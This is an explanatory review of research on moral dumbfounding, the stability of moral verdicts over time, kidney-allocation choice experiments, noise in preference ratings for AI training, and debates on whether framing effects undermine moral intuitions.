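Royzman and colleagues suspected that people doubted the act was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83), but doubted that the relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the assurances at 40 or below.

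In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students in roughly the way Haidt's team had. The interviewer stressed that the act was consensual, private and safe, and that no harm "has occurred or will occur". The counts were as follows:

- 21 of the 28 students condemned the act.
- 19 of these 21 heard the interviewer's counterargument, and none of them changed their verdict.
- 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt that it was wrong.
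- All 21 said, when asked directly, that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

Most of these students showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded, yet all of them still had a reason. Royzman and colleagues pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible, which suggests that an interviewer can change what people are willing to say without changing what they believe.

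The third study was designed to count the people who truly had no reason for their verdict. Fifty-three students gave a verdict on the story. Four weeks later, they said whether they believed its assurances and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that harmless acts of this kind are acceptable. Four of those 14 had still called the act "not OK".

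Royzman and colleagues interviewed these four. One withdrew her verdict, and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. A third said that "not OK" had described society's norms, not his own opinion. The fourth acknowledged the contradiction but did not resolve it. That left 1 dumbfounded person out of 53 (1.9%), which the researchers reported as not significantly different from zero.

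The sample is too small to show that dumbfounding is practically nonexistent, because one case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The interviews may also have removed real cases. Someone who condemns an act without a reason, then drops the verdict when a researcher points this out weeks later, was arguably dumbfounded until then.

### Risk as a reason

The interviewer's main reply, that no harm was done, is a weak answer to anyone who thinks the act was reckless. Drunk driving, for example, is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. In effect, the interviewer asked students to judge a decision by a lucky outcome, which Baron and Hershey considered a mistake in the surgery case. Students who refused may have been reasoning well.

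Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this explanation in 2019. They made Julie and Mark first cousins so that fewer people would give the most severe rating. Among 238 people, those who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more wrong (correlation 0.64). The correlation was 0.42 for the story about eating human flesh. In a further study, disgust, perceived risk and condemnation were all positively correlated, so the link between disgust and condemnation might partly reflect perceived risk.

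These correlations could also arise because people who condemn an act then exaggerate its dangers. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 636 people. Some read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as failed contraception, while others read about three irrelevant changes to the story, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins (d = 0.23) and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the laboratory assistant (d = 0.29).

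So thinking about risk can make people's verdicts harsher, but the effect was small, and people who got no reminder already condemned both acts on average. They may have thought of the risks themselves or responded to something else. The experiment also did not measure dumbfounding, so it shows that risk is an available reason and has some influence, but not that it was behind the verdicts of people who said they had no reason.

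### Having a reason and acting on it

People can agree with a reason that played no part in their decision. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Pat, who doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend John adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!", although he had already decided without considering the crowds.

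McHugh and colleagues argue that Royzman's team made this kind of mistake when they excluded everyone who endorsed a supporting reason. They count a reason as the basis of a verdict only if the person states it without prompting and applies it consistently to other cases. They tested this in three online studies of the incest story. Participants gave a verdict, typed their reasons and read counterarguments. They then chose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The researchers counted the second answer as dumbfounding.

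The table shows how many people gave that answer among those who remained after each exclusion rule.

| Who is excluded | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Anyone who endorsed a supporting reason (Royzman's rule) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Only those who also stated that reason themselves | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| As above, but a harm-based reason counts only if applied consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

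The first study again found practically no dumbfounding under Royzman's rule. In the largest study, that rule left 9 cases of dumbfounding among 502 people (1.8%), almost exactly the rate Royzman and colleagues had found. The strictest test of what counts as a reason left 69 cases (13.7%). The two teams therefore disagree more about who should count as having a reason than about how people respond.

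McHugh and colleagues have a good argument against relying on endorsement alone. In each study, more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the act also endorsed a principle that was supposed to explain why others condemned it, including 66 of 125 in the largest study. When a principle is that common among people who do not condemn the act, endorsing it does not show that it led someone else to condemn the act.

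Their own consistency test is too demanding, though. They stated the harm-based reason as the principle that it is wrong for two people to do something that might harm them, then asked participants whether boxing and contact sports are wrong. Only one of the 111 people in the second study stated, endorsed and consistently applied this principle, but hardly anyone believes it in that form. A person can object to risking a family relationship for one night's fun without objecting to rugby, where the injuries are different and the players know what to expect. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

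Requiring people to state their reason is more sensible, but it can also miss real reasons, because a person who types one sentence in an online survey may have several others in mind. The true rate of dumbfounding for this story probably lies between the two teams' estimates, and the evidence does not narrow it much further.

### Whether "it's just wrong" is a reason

Estimates of dumbfounding also depend on whether researchers count unsupported declarations such as "it's just wrong". *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found rates of 20% and 16% in two computer-based studies when it counted only people who admitted having no reason, and 32% and 24% when it included these declarations.

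Royzman and colleagues regard declarations like "It's immoral" as poorly expressed principles. Six students in their interviews began with such statements, and all six appealed to a moral rule when asked to elaborate. McHugh and colleagues reply that restating an intuition as a rule does not give a reason for it.

Kronqvist and Elgabsi think the researchers dismissed the obvious reason, which is that Julie and Mark are brother and sister. This is the first fact in the story, and for many people it is what makes the act wrong. The interviewer treats it as a detail and asks for another reason, usually a harm. Kronqvist and Elgabsi conclude that participants are "conceptually confounded" because they don't know whether to think of the case as incest or as consensual sex between adults.

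Part of this disagreement is about where justification may stop. Anyone who has to give a reason for every reason will eventually run out, including someone who says that an act is wrong because it causes pain. Haidt's team seems to have accepted harm as a final reason but not to have accepted a rule against incest as one. They applied a similar standard when they dipped a sterilized cockroach into a glass of juice and invited students to drink it. If students still refused after hearing that the cockroach was germ-free, the team treated them as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues object that not wanting to drink something revolting is a good reason to refuse it.

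The opposite mistake is to always count "because it's incest" as a sufficient reason. Nobody who can name the act they condemn could then be dumbfounded, and experiments could not test whether dumbfounding occurs.

### When people have less attention to spare

If people assemble their reasons after reaching a verdict, distraction should make it harder to give reasons but leave the verdict alone. Researchers test this with cognitive load, an extra task that takes up part of a person's attention. In a preregistered study of 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reported that participants under load gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but did not change their verdicts. McHugh (2018) reported in a conference paper that load reduced reason-giving in two of four earlier studies.

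The large study fits Haidt's model, but critics of the model can explain it too. A distracted person may fail to recall a reason that led to the verdict. The result does show that people can keep a verdict without being able to give reasons for it.

### A steady verdict with changeable reasons

Moral dumbfounding often appears beside framing and order effects as further evidence that moral judgment is unreliable, but it is not a form of instability, because the verdict stays put when the arguments change. Across the three studies in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, only 65 of 723 people moved between calling the act wrong, neutral and right after reading the counterarguments. A person could be dumbfounded about incest and still give the same answer every time anyone asked. (Whether reasons explain the changes that do occur over time is a separate question.)

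Dumbfounding can involve a different kind of inconsistency. People contradict themselves if they believe that harmless acts are never wrong, that a particular act was harmless, and that it was wrong. Any of the three beliefs could be the mistaken one. In Royzman's interviews, one student resolved the conflict by giving up the verdict that the act was wrong, and another by giving up the principle that harmless acts are never wrong.

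### What stated reasons can show

If dumbfounding is common, the reasons people state are poor evidence of what drives their verdicts. Suppose Anna condemns Julie and Mark and says incest causes birth defects. If that were her only reason, she should stop condemning them once she is sure Julie can't become pregnant. In Royzman's second study, 8 of the 21 students who condemned the act cited the dangers of inbreeding. The interviewer told students there was no risk of pregnancy, and none of those who heard this changed their verdict.

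This is only suggestive, because most people have more than one reason. If Anna also worries about the siblings' relationship, ruling out pregnancy removes only part of her case. A better test is to change one feature of the story at a time and see whether verdicts change. If Anna's explanation is right, she should be more lenient toward infertile siblings, and a researcher can check that without relying on her own account of her reasons. The same caution applies to arguments from AI models trained to defend moral verdicts.

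Even if the highest estimates are right, people's stated reasons still have some value. In the three studies by McHugh and colleagues, between 72% and 77% of those who still called the act wrong after the counterarguments said that they could give a valid reason. The incest story is also an extreme case, since it was written to rule out the usual reasons. People may explain their verdicts more accurately when they judge a broken promise or a stolen wallet, where the obvious reason is available and nobody is arguing against it.

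Dumbfounding also does not show that a verdict is wrong. English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" does not, though few could state the rule. People may likewise respond to morally relevant features without being able to name them. McHugh cites a 2006 study by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which people made moral judgments that fitted certain principles they could not state. A rule can also have a purpose that many of its followers never learned. In Royzman's third study, most of the students who considered norm violations inherently wrong defended this position, when asked, by pointing to bad consequences for people in general.

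But a verdict that someone cannot explain does not deserve trust just because it might be responding to something that matters. People have also said "it's just wrong" about sex between two men, and many who once felt sure of that verdict now reject it. In both cases the speaker may be equally confident and equally unable to give reasons. It is more useful to look at what changes the verdict. If Anna's condemnation weakens when a story removes the risk to the family, she is probably responding to that risk, whether or not she can say so. If it changes only when the couple's appearance does, she has a bias she is unaware of.

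## How often people change their verdict on the same case

People also change moral verdicts when the question stays the same. Researchers measure this with test-retest studies, in which the same people judge the same cases again after a delay. The simplest of these studies keep the wording, order and response format fixed, so none of them can explain a changed answer. The changes come mostly from noise, along with any genuine changes of mind and unrecorded factors such as tiredness.

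In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2016), Helzer and colleagues asked people whether the acts in five sacrificial dilemmas were appropriate, then asked them again at least eight days later. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers considered this highly consistent.

You can't tell how many verdicts changed from the correlation between two rounds of judgments. Suppose Anna judges five acts, approving of the first two and rejecting the rest. A week later she approves of the last two and rejects the rest. She has reversed four of her five verdicts, but her average is the same, so a correlation based on people's averages would miss the change. Similarly, if everyone's ratings became two points harsher, the correlation would be 1, even though many people might have moved from approval to disapproval.

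### Reversals within a week

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, and counted how often their judgments changed. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 as "neither". The characters had new names in the second session to make the stories harder to recognize.

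Overall, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. About another 11% moved onto the midpoint or off it.

| What the agent could do to save the others | Ratings that changed | Verdicts reversed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas: send poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Shark: draw a shark toward one swimmer | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Expedition: cut a fellow hostage's throat | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
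| Baby: smother a crying baby while hiding from soldiers | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Footbridge: push a man in front of a railroad car | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Transplant: kill a patient for his organs | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |

Shark and Transplant have nearly the same correlation, but twice as many people reversed their verdict on Shark. This is probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient in Transplant, and when answers differ little between people, the correlation tends to be low even if few of them change their verdict.

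The average reversal was 3.56 points on a scale whose ends are 6 points apart, which is more than a slight shift across the midpoint. Reversals also came from many participants rather than a few unreliable ones. In total, 54% of participants reversed at least one verdict and 21% reversed two or more, close to the roughly 59% and 19% expected if everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma.

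Within-subjects framing experiments need these figures as a baseline. If 14% of people reverse their verdict when they read a dilemma in new words a week later, the new wording may have had no effect, because just as many might have reversed it on rereading the original.

### Few changes came from reasons

Someone who thinks about a dilemma for a week and changes their mind has not made an error. To find out how often participants had done this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days and analyzed the answers of 241 people.

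Many changes of verdict did not last, though a change made for a reason usually should. Compared with people who had kept their verdict on a dilemma between the first two sessions, those who had reversed it had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier thesis on the same data, reports that a one-point change in a rating between two sessions went with an average change of 0.39 points in the opposite direction by the following session. If each rating were a fixed opinion plus fresh random error, this rebound would be half a point, because the error in the middle rating affects both changes. If every change lasted, there would be no rebound. On this simple model, nearly four fifths of the variation in people's changes was therefore temporary.

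Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether reflective people changed their verdicts more. Scores for open-minded thinking, enjoyment of hard thinking and success on trick math problems did not predict whether ratings changed. Two of the three scores weakly predicted reversals, one predicting more and the other fewer.

When asked directly, almost half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, and 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. This 16% made 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions, so they reversed their verdicts only slightly more often than everyone else. Some of them had not changed any of their ratings.

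None of these three tests is decisive, because people are often wrong about why they judge as they do, as the research on dumbfounding suggests, and they can think of a good reason one week and forget it the next. But all three support the same conclusion, and someone who forgets their reason within a week does not have a very settled view.

### Other moral questions, and careless answers

Verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas seem about as stable as answers to other moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas are designed to be hard. The studies of other questionnaires that Rehren compared found test-retest correlations between 0.46 and 0.87, and the correlations for sacrificial dilemmas fall within that range.

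Rehren also reanalyzed 127 people's answers to general moral statements, such as that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Depending on the topic, 13% to 20% of answers changed sides over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. These rates are close to the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for the dilemmas after just one week.

If people's opinions mainly drifted over time, they should change many more of their answers after longer gaps. Comparing studies with different gaps gives only a rough test of this, because the questions and the people were different. *Moralized Rationality* allows a cleaner comparison because everyone answered the same questionnaire about whether relying on logic and evidence is a moral matter. The test-retest correlation was 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four. Most of the instability therefore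 seems to appear quickly and then stop growing, as expected if it comes from noise.

Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people's attitudes toward 19 topics in five studies and found that attitudes were more stable the more people saw them as a matter of morality. This held even after the researchers accounted for how certain people were and how important they found the topic.

Some of the instability may still be measurement error, meaning that the survey failed to record a stable judgment. A participant might skim the story or click the wrong button. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded people who failed an attention check, but someone can pass that check and then read the next story carelessly. A better test is to include cases so clear that only a careless person would change their answer.

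### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the elderly relatives who depended on them, their time on the waiting list, how much they could work afterward and their weight. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled.

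Fifty-two people judged the same six pairs repeatedly, and their consistency depended heavily on the pair. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three clear pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six.

Carelessness can explain only a little of this difference. Even in clear cases, someone clicking at random would choose the wrong patient half the time. People departed from their usual answer in at most 1% of the clear cases, so random clicking probably affected no more than about 2% of answers. That would account for only about 1 of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability in the controversial cases. A pop-up also asked participants to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

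Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, each of whom completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight ways, including their children, past violent crimes and drinking. The researchers again repeated six pairs twice per session and built them to vary in difficulty:

- In two pairs, seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other.
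- In two pairs, two facts favored each patient and the rest were equal. In one of these, Patient A was obese and had no children, while Patient B had a normal weight and three children but also two serious crimes and a daily drink.
- In two pairs, four facts favored each patient.

Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, and it was lowest in the first two pairs.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% reversal rate for the dilemmas, because instability here is the share of a person's answers that differ from their most common answer. Suppose Anna chooses Patient A nine times out of ten. Her instability is 10%, but two of her ten answers picked at random have a 20% chance of differing. By this second measure, people in Boerstler's study contradicted themselves about a fifth of the time on the controversial pairs. Part of this could be an order effect, because the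 facts appeared in a new order each time.

### Close calls

Both teams found that people were less stable when the two patients' claims were nearly equal by the person's own standards. To estimate those standards, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the differences between the patients:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses Patient A. Suppose Anna's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each child. Patient A would gain 15 more years than Patient B, which is worth 1.5. If neither has children, Anna chooses A about 82% of the time. If B has two children, A's lead shrinks to 0.5 and Anna chooses A about 62% of the time. Her weights are the same in both cases, but she changes her verdict more often in the second.

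Close calls may make people answer erratically, but erratic answers can also make all of a person's decisions look like close calls, because the model then gives every fact a small weight. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Among the controversial pairs, a bigger lead was still clearly linked to steadier answers (a rank correlation of 0.54).

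How evenly the facts balance seems to matter more than how many there are to compare. In one of Boerstler's clear cases, all five facts differed, as in the controversial ones, yet people gave their usual answer 99% of the time. Haste is a poor explanation for the changed answers, because in the controversial cases people took a median of 8 seconds when they went against their usual answer and 6 seconds when they gave it.

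Weak preferences are also unstable outside morality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI systems' replies and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, but only 17 times out of 29 (59%) when they had first called it "slightly better".

People who change their verdict may be indifferent between the options. The kidney studies forced a choice, so someone who thought two patients had equal claims still had to pick one. Boerstler and colleagues accept that such a person's values may be stable, but add that the result matters to the patients. Indifference is a weaker explanation for the dilemmas, where people could answer "neither" and many still moved from one side to the other.

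### Do people change their rules?

A person might also change how much they care about each fact from one session to the next. To check, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched for 80% of pairs when both models were of the same person, and for 73% when they were of different people.

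The small gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with strangers may understate the real difference. The models of different people were based on all of each person's sessions, while those of the same person were based on one session each and were therefore less precise. Even a simulated judge who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 89% agreement between sessions. Real people scored lower, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people's decision rules changed. But a person with a fixed rule and some random error would also score below 89%.

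Keswani and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of real change. They found that models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart in time, which random error alone would not cause. But the correlation was only −0.12, so time accounted for little of the disagreement.

Participants also changed in different ways. Those who gave consistent answers to the repeated pairs came to rely more on the one fact they cared about most. Others gave inconsistent answers but kept giving each fact much the same weight. The largest group, 153 people, gave inconsistent answers and also kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

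### Predicting a person who wavers

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. They compared the 153 people whose answers and fitted rules were both unstable with 147 people who were stable in both respects. A small neural network trained on one person's choices had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 percentage points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the small network for every group.

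For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase as people answered more questions after the ones used for training. The increase was statistically significant in three of four tests.

A model can have a higher error rate without having learned the wrong values. Suppose a model identifies Anna's usual choice 90% of the time, but Anna departs from it 20% of the time. The model's measured error rate will be 26%, because it also gets marked wrong when Anna departs from a choice it identified correctly. A fairer test would compare the model's predictions with each person's most common answer to the repeated pairs.

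### Moral learning or noise

When a person's verdicts on the same case change, an AI system could follow the earlier verdicts, the later ones, an average or none of them. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why the person changed. The system should follow the later verdicts if the person has learned something, but it should ignore changes caused by fatigue or distraction.

Choices alone often aren't enough to distinguish these causes. The people who came to rely on a single fact may have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient, or they may have worked out over dozens of decisions what mattered most to them, and either would lead to the same choices.

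A third session helps because changes caused by noise tend to reverse. But a change that persists may not reflect a new principle, since someone who has learned to skim will probably keep skimming. Researchers could ask participants a few more questions after a long rest. Those who were tired should start using the other facts again, while those with a new principle should not. Researchers could also check whether a person's changes are consistent. If Anna decides that having children should not give a patient priority, her choices should change in every pair where that fact was decisive and stay the same elsewhere.

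Knowing people's reasons would also help. Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect explanations as well as choices, though people may invent an explanation after choosing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest an experiment that depends less on self-report, in which researchers give some participants arguments against their verdicts between sessions and see whether they change their verdicts more than the others do. A simpler option is to show people their two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by.

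Sometimes the content of a question is enough to identify noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for conflicting scores that the same person had given to identical AI replies. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is unlikely that they learned anything between ratings that would explain such different scores. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. That person may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second, both of which are reasonable views.

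### Asking more than once

The simplest remedy for noise is to ask the person again and combine the answers. Suppose a person gives their usual verdict 86% of the time and each answer is independent. A single answer will differ from their usual verdict 14% of the time, the majority of three answers 5% of the time, and the majority of five 2% of the time. The method helps much less with very close calls. If the person gives their usual verdict 60% of the time, taking the majority of three answers raises that only to 65%.

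Boerstler and colleagues therefore recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are high. Asking once may be enough when one answer is clearly better, but the difficult cases reveal the most about where a person sets the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

Repetition has a limit, which van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured with 1.2 million guesses about the number of objects in a container at a Dutch casino chain. They divided the error in each guess into three parts:

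error = shared bias + personal bias + random noise

Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. Averaging different people's guesses also reduces personal bias, but neither method removes a bias that everyone shares. Personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, so after correcting for learning, averaging endless guesses from one person was no better than averaging one guess each from two people. Averaging two guesses from the same person reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% if they made both at the same time, and by about 30% if they made them more than five weeks apart.

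In moral judgment, though, apparent personal bias may be a sincere difference in values, and averaging people's judgments to remove it would not necessarily make the result more accurate.

Noise can also shift an average if the scale has ends, and collecting more ratings would not correct the shift. Someone who means to rate a request's harmfulness at 95 out of 100 can err upward by only 5 points but downward by 95. This may help explain why, in harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average.

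Repetition can make a bias more visible. In the earlier example, people answer "permissible" to Switch 60% of the time under the saving wording and 40% under the killing wording. If a researcher asks one of them 25 times under each wording, the majority answer will be "permissible" about 85% of the time under the first and 15% under the second. The gap between the wordings grows from 20 points to about 70 because the random errors that partly hid it cancel out. For the same reason, a reward model trained on more ratings of the same kind will reproduce their shared bias more precisely.

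Researchers can counter a known bias by varying the cue that causes it. If half the questions use each wording, the two shifts cancel out, provided they are equally large. This works only for cues the researchers have thought to vary.

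## How much of moral judgment is error

Researchers can average many answers or vary a survey's wording, but a person deciding whether to trust their own judgment can rarely do either. Philosophers disagree about whether framing and order effects should make people distrust their moral judgments in general.

### The argument from framing

The dispute is about moral intuitions, which Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defines as strong, immediate moral beliefs. Suppose Anna sees a man kick a dog and believes at once that this is wrong. According to moral intuitionism, she can be justified in believing it even if she can't infer it from anything else she believes. Sinnott-Armstrong argued against this view in 2008. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, which counts order effects as a kind of framing, in five steps:

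1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, they are not justified in holding them without support from inference.
2. Wherever framing affects people's moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to know that step 3 is true.
5. So people are not justified in holding moral intuitions in those circumstances without support from inference.

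The intuitions could still be true even if the conclusion is right. Anna could keep using them if she could check them against something more reliable, as a cook can check an unreliable thermometer against a better one. But her other moral beliefs may rest on intuitions too, so she may have nothing more reliable to check against. She could restate the case in other words, or think about a different case first, and see whether her verdict stays the same. This may not work well in practice, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that neither expertise in philosophy nor an instruction to imagine other versions of a case reduced order effects.

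### How often a frame decides the verdict

Demaree-Cotton accepts step 1 but questions steps 2 and 3. She argues that people are justified in believing most of what they see, even though they sometimes misperceive things. In her view, framing makes an intuition unreliable only if it is likely enough that the person would have given the opposite verdict under another frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had called the probability of error large without estimating it from the experiments.

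Demaree-Cotton estimated how often framing changes moral judgments by comparing groups that had judged the same claim under different frames. For each pair of groups, she calculated the difference between the percentages who agreed with the claim. The average difference across 30 statistically significant effects was 20 percentage points, and she concluded that a random participant had about an 80% chance of giving the same answer under the other frame. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief had a 45% chance of error, so Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably high enough for at least initial justification.

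Her average covers a narrow range of frames. Of the 30 gaps, 26 came from changing the order of cases and 4 from replacing "you" with a named stranger, an effect that larger studies have not found. None came from describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost. Half of the 30 came from one study of philosophers and non-philosophers. The average also leaves out 12 comparisons that showed no significant effect. Including them at their observed size would lower the average to about 16 points.

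### A lie about a used car

A study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996), also on Demaree-Cotton's list, shows what can and cannot be inferred from such a gap. In their story, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles. When Kathy asks him which year's cars were defective, he says 1983, and she buys the car.

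Participants rated how immoral Nick's lie to Kathy was in three versions of a story, in which she was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Half read the versions in that order and half in reverse. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with only 66% of those who read the friend version first.

Nobody judged the story in both orders, so the study could not count the people whose answer depended on the order. The two percentages do set limits, however. Suppose that a share *a* of people would say "worse" only if the stranger came first, and a share *b* would say it only if the friend came first. Everyone else would give the same answer in either order. The gap between the groups is *a* − *b*, or 22 points, so the total share of people who would change their answer is:

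a + b = 22% + 2b

This total is smallest when *b* is zero. At most, *b* can be 12%, because only 12% of people did not say "worse" when the stranger came first. The total therefore lies between 22% and 46%.

| Answer if the stranger comes first | Answer if the friend comes first | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | 66% | 54% |
| Worse | Not worse | 22% | 34% |
| Not worse | Worse | 0% | 12% |
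| Not worse | Not worse | 12% | 0% |
| Total who change | | 22% | 46% |

Demaree-Cotton uses the lower limit, which assumes that the order never moves anyone against the general trend. She states this assumption openly, but it is doubtful. One reader may try to match their first rating while another looks for a contrast, so the same order could push them in opposite directions. If people's answers in the two orders were statistically independent, 38% would change.

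The limits are even wider for other studies. In Wiegmann and colleagues' train experiment, 32% of one group and 68% of the other said that Karl should not throw the switch. Those figures are consistent with anywhere from 36% to 100% of people answering differently had they been in the other group.

Some people would change their answer even if they read the story twice in the same order. Suppose that each answer has a 5% chance of being the opposite of what the person would normally say, and that the order shifts normal answers only in the direction of the trend. The order would then have to determine the normal answer of about 24% of people to produce the observed 88% and 66%. About 29% of people would answer differently in the two orders, but nearly 10% would answer differently if they saw the same order twice. Random error can be larger than assumed here. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong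 repeated sacrificial dilemmas a week later, people reversed 14% of their verdicts.

### From changed answers to wrong answers

If order is morally irrelevant, someone whose answer depends on it is wrong in one order and right in the other. So if both orders are equally common, the error rate is at least half the share of people who change their answer. If 22% change, at least 11% of answers are wrong, and if 46% change, at least 23% are. By this reasoning, Demaree-Cotton's 20% implies a minimum error rate of 10%, far below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%.

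These error rates are minimums, because people who give the same answer in both orders can be wrong both times. Calling intuitions "80% reliable" is therefore too generous, since the figure measures only how well they resist one irrelevant cue.

If every moral question has one right answer for everyone, disagreement raises the minimum share of judgments that are wrong. If lying to a friend really is worse, 12% of one group and 34% of the other were wrong, an average of 23%. If it isn't worse, the average is 77%. In the train experiment, half of the answers about the switch were wrong whichever answer is correct.

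That is above Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, but the figure is so high because people disagree, not because of the order of the cases. If both groups had split evenly, there would be no order effect, and half of the judgments would still be wrong. Disagreement therefore threatens intuitions about hard cases more than framing does, at least for anyone who thinks that people with different values can't all be right.

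### Measuring inconsistency directly

McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton missed many published studies and that subtracting group percentages hides differences between people and between kinds of intuition. They conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. Their own averages do not show this, because even before correcting for publication bias, their average effect of wording corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

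They also point out that how much unreliability is too much depends on what is at stake. A 10% error rate may be acceptable in opinions about table manners but not in verdicts that could break up a family. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that important beliefs may need a higher standard, but replies that Sinnott-Armstrong would have to argue for that standard.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing effect within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of *some* moral judgments. This supports step 3 of the argument, but only for the kinds of judgment they tested and not for moral intuitions in general.

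A larger experiment in *Fallible but improvable* measured inconsistency directly by having 1,313 people judge pairs of morally equivalent cases. Their two answers differed in 62% of the pairs. That is much higher than Demaree-Cotton's 20%, but it counts any difference on the six-point scale, and when answers differed, the average difference was only about 1.7 points. Many of these people may have judged both acts wrong, but one slightly more wrong than the other.

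When participants could reconsider, they made their answers match in 46% of the inconsistent pairs. The rate was 38% if they saw the cases separately again and 52% if they saw them side by side. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent did not help significantly more. The average inconsistency score fell from 5.16 to 3.16 out of 25. Random error alone can't explain this drop, because it would also have made some answers differ that had matched at first. But at least a third of all the pairs remained inconsistent, including some that people had openly recognized as inconsistent.

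### Hard cases and easy ones

Most of the experiments use dilemmas that are unusual and hard to judge, so they probably exaggerate how unstable moral judgment is in everyday life. Demaree-Cotton cites a 1998 review of framing research outside morality, which found weaker effects, or none, when people had strong attitudes or a personal stake. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording or context could shake his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child.

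He is probably right, and the model of a rating as a response to the merits plus irrelevant cues and random error (M + C + E) explains why. A cue that shifts a rating by 10 points on a 100-point scale can change the verdict on an act that would otherwise get a 52, but not on one that would get a 95. Random error likewise changed far more answers in Boerstler and colleagues' controversial kidney cases than in their clear ones.

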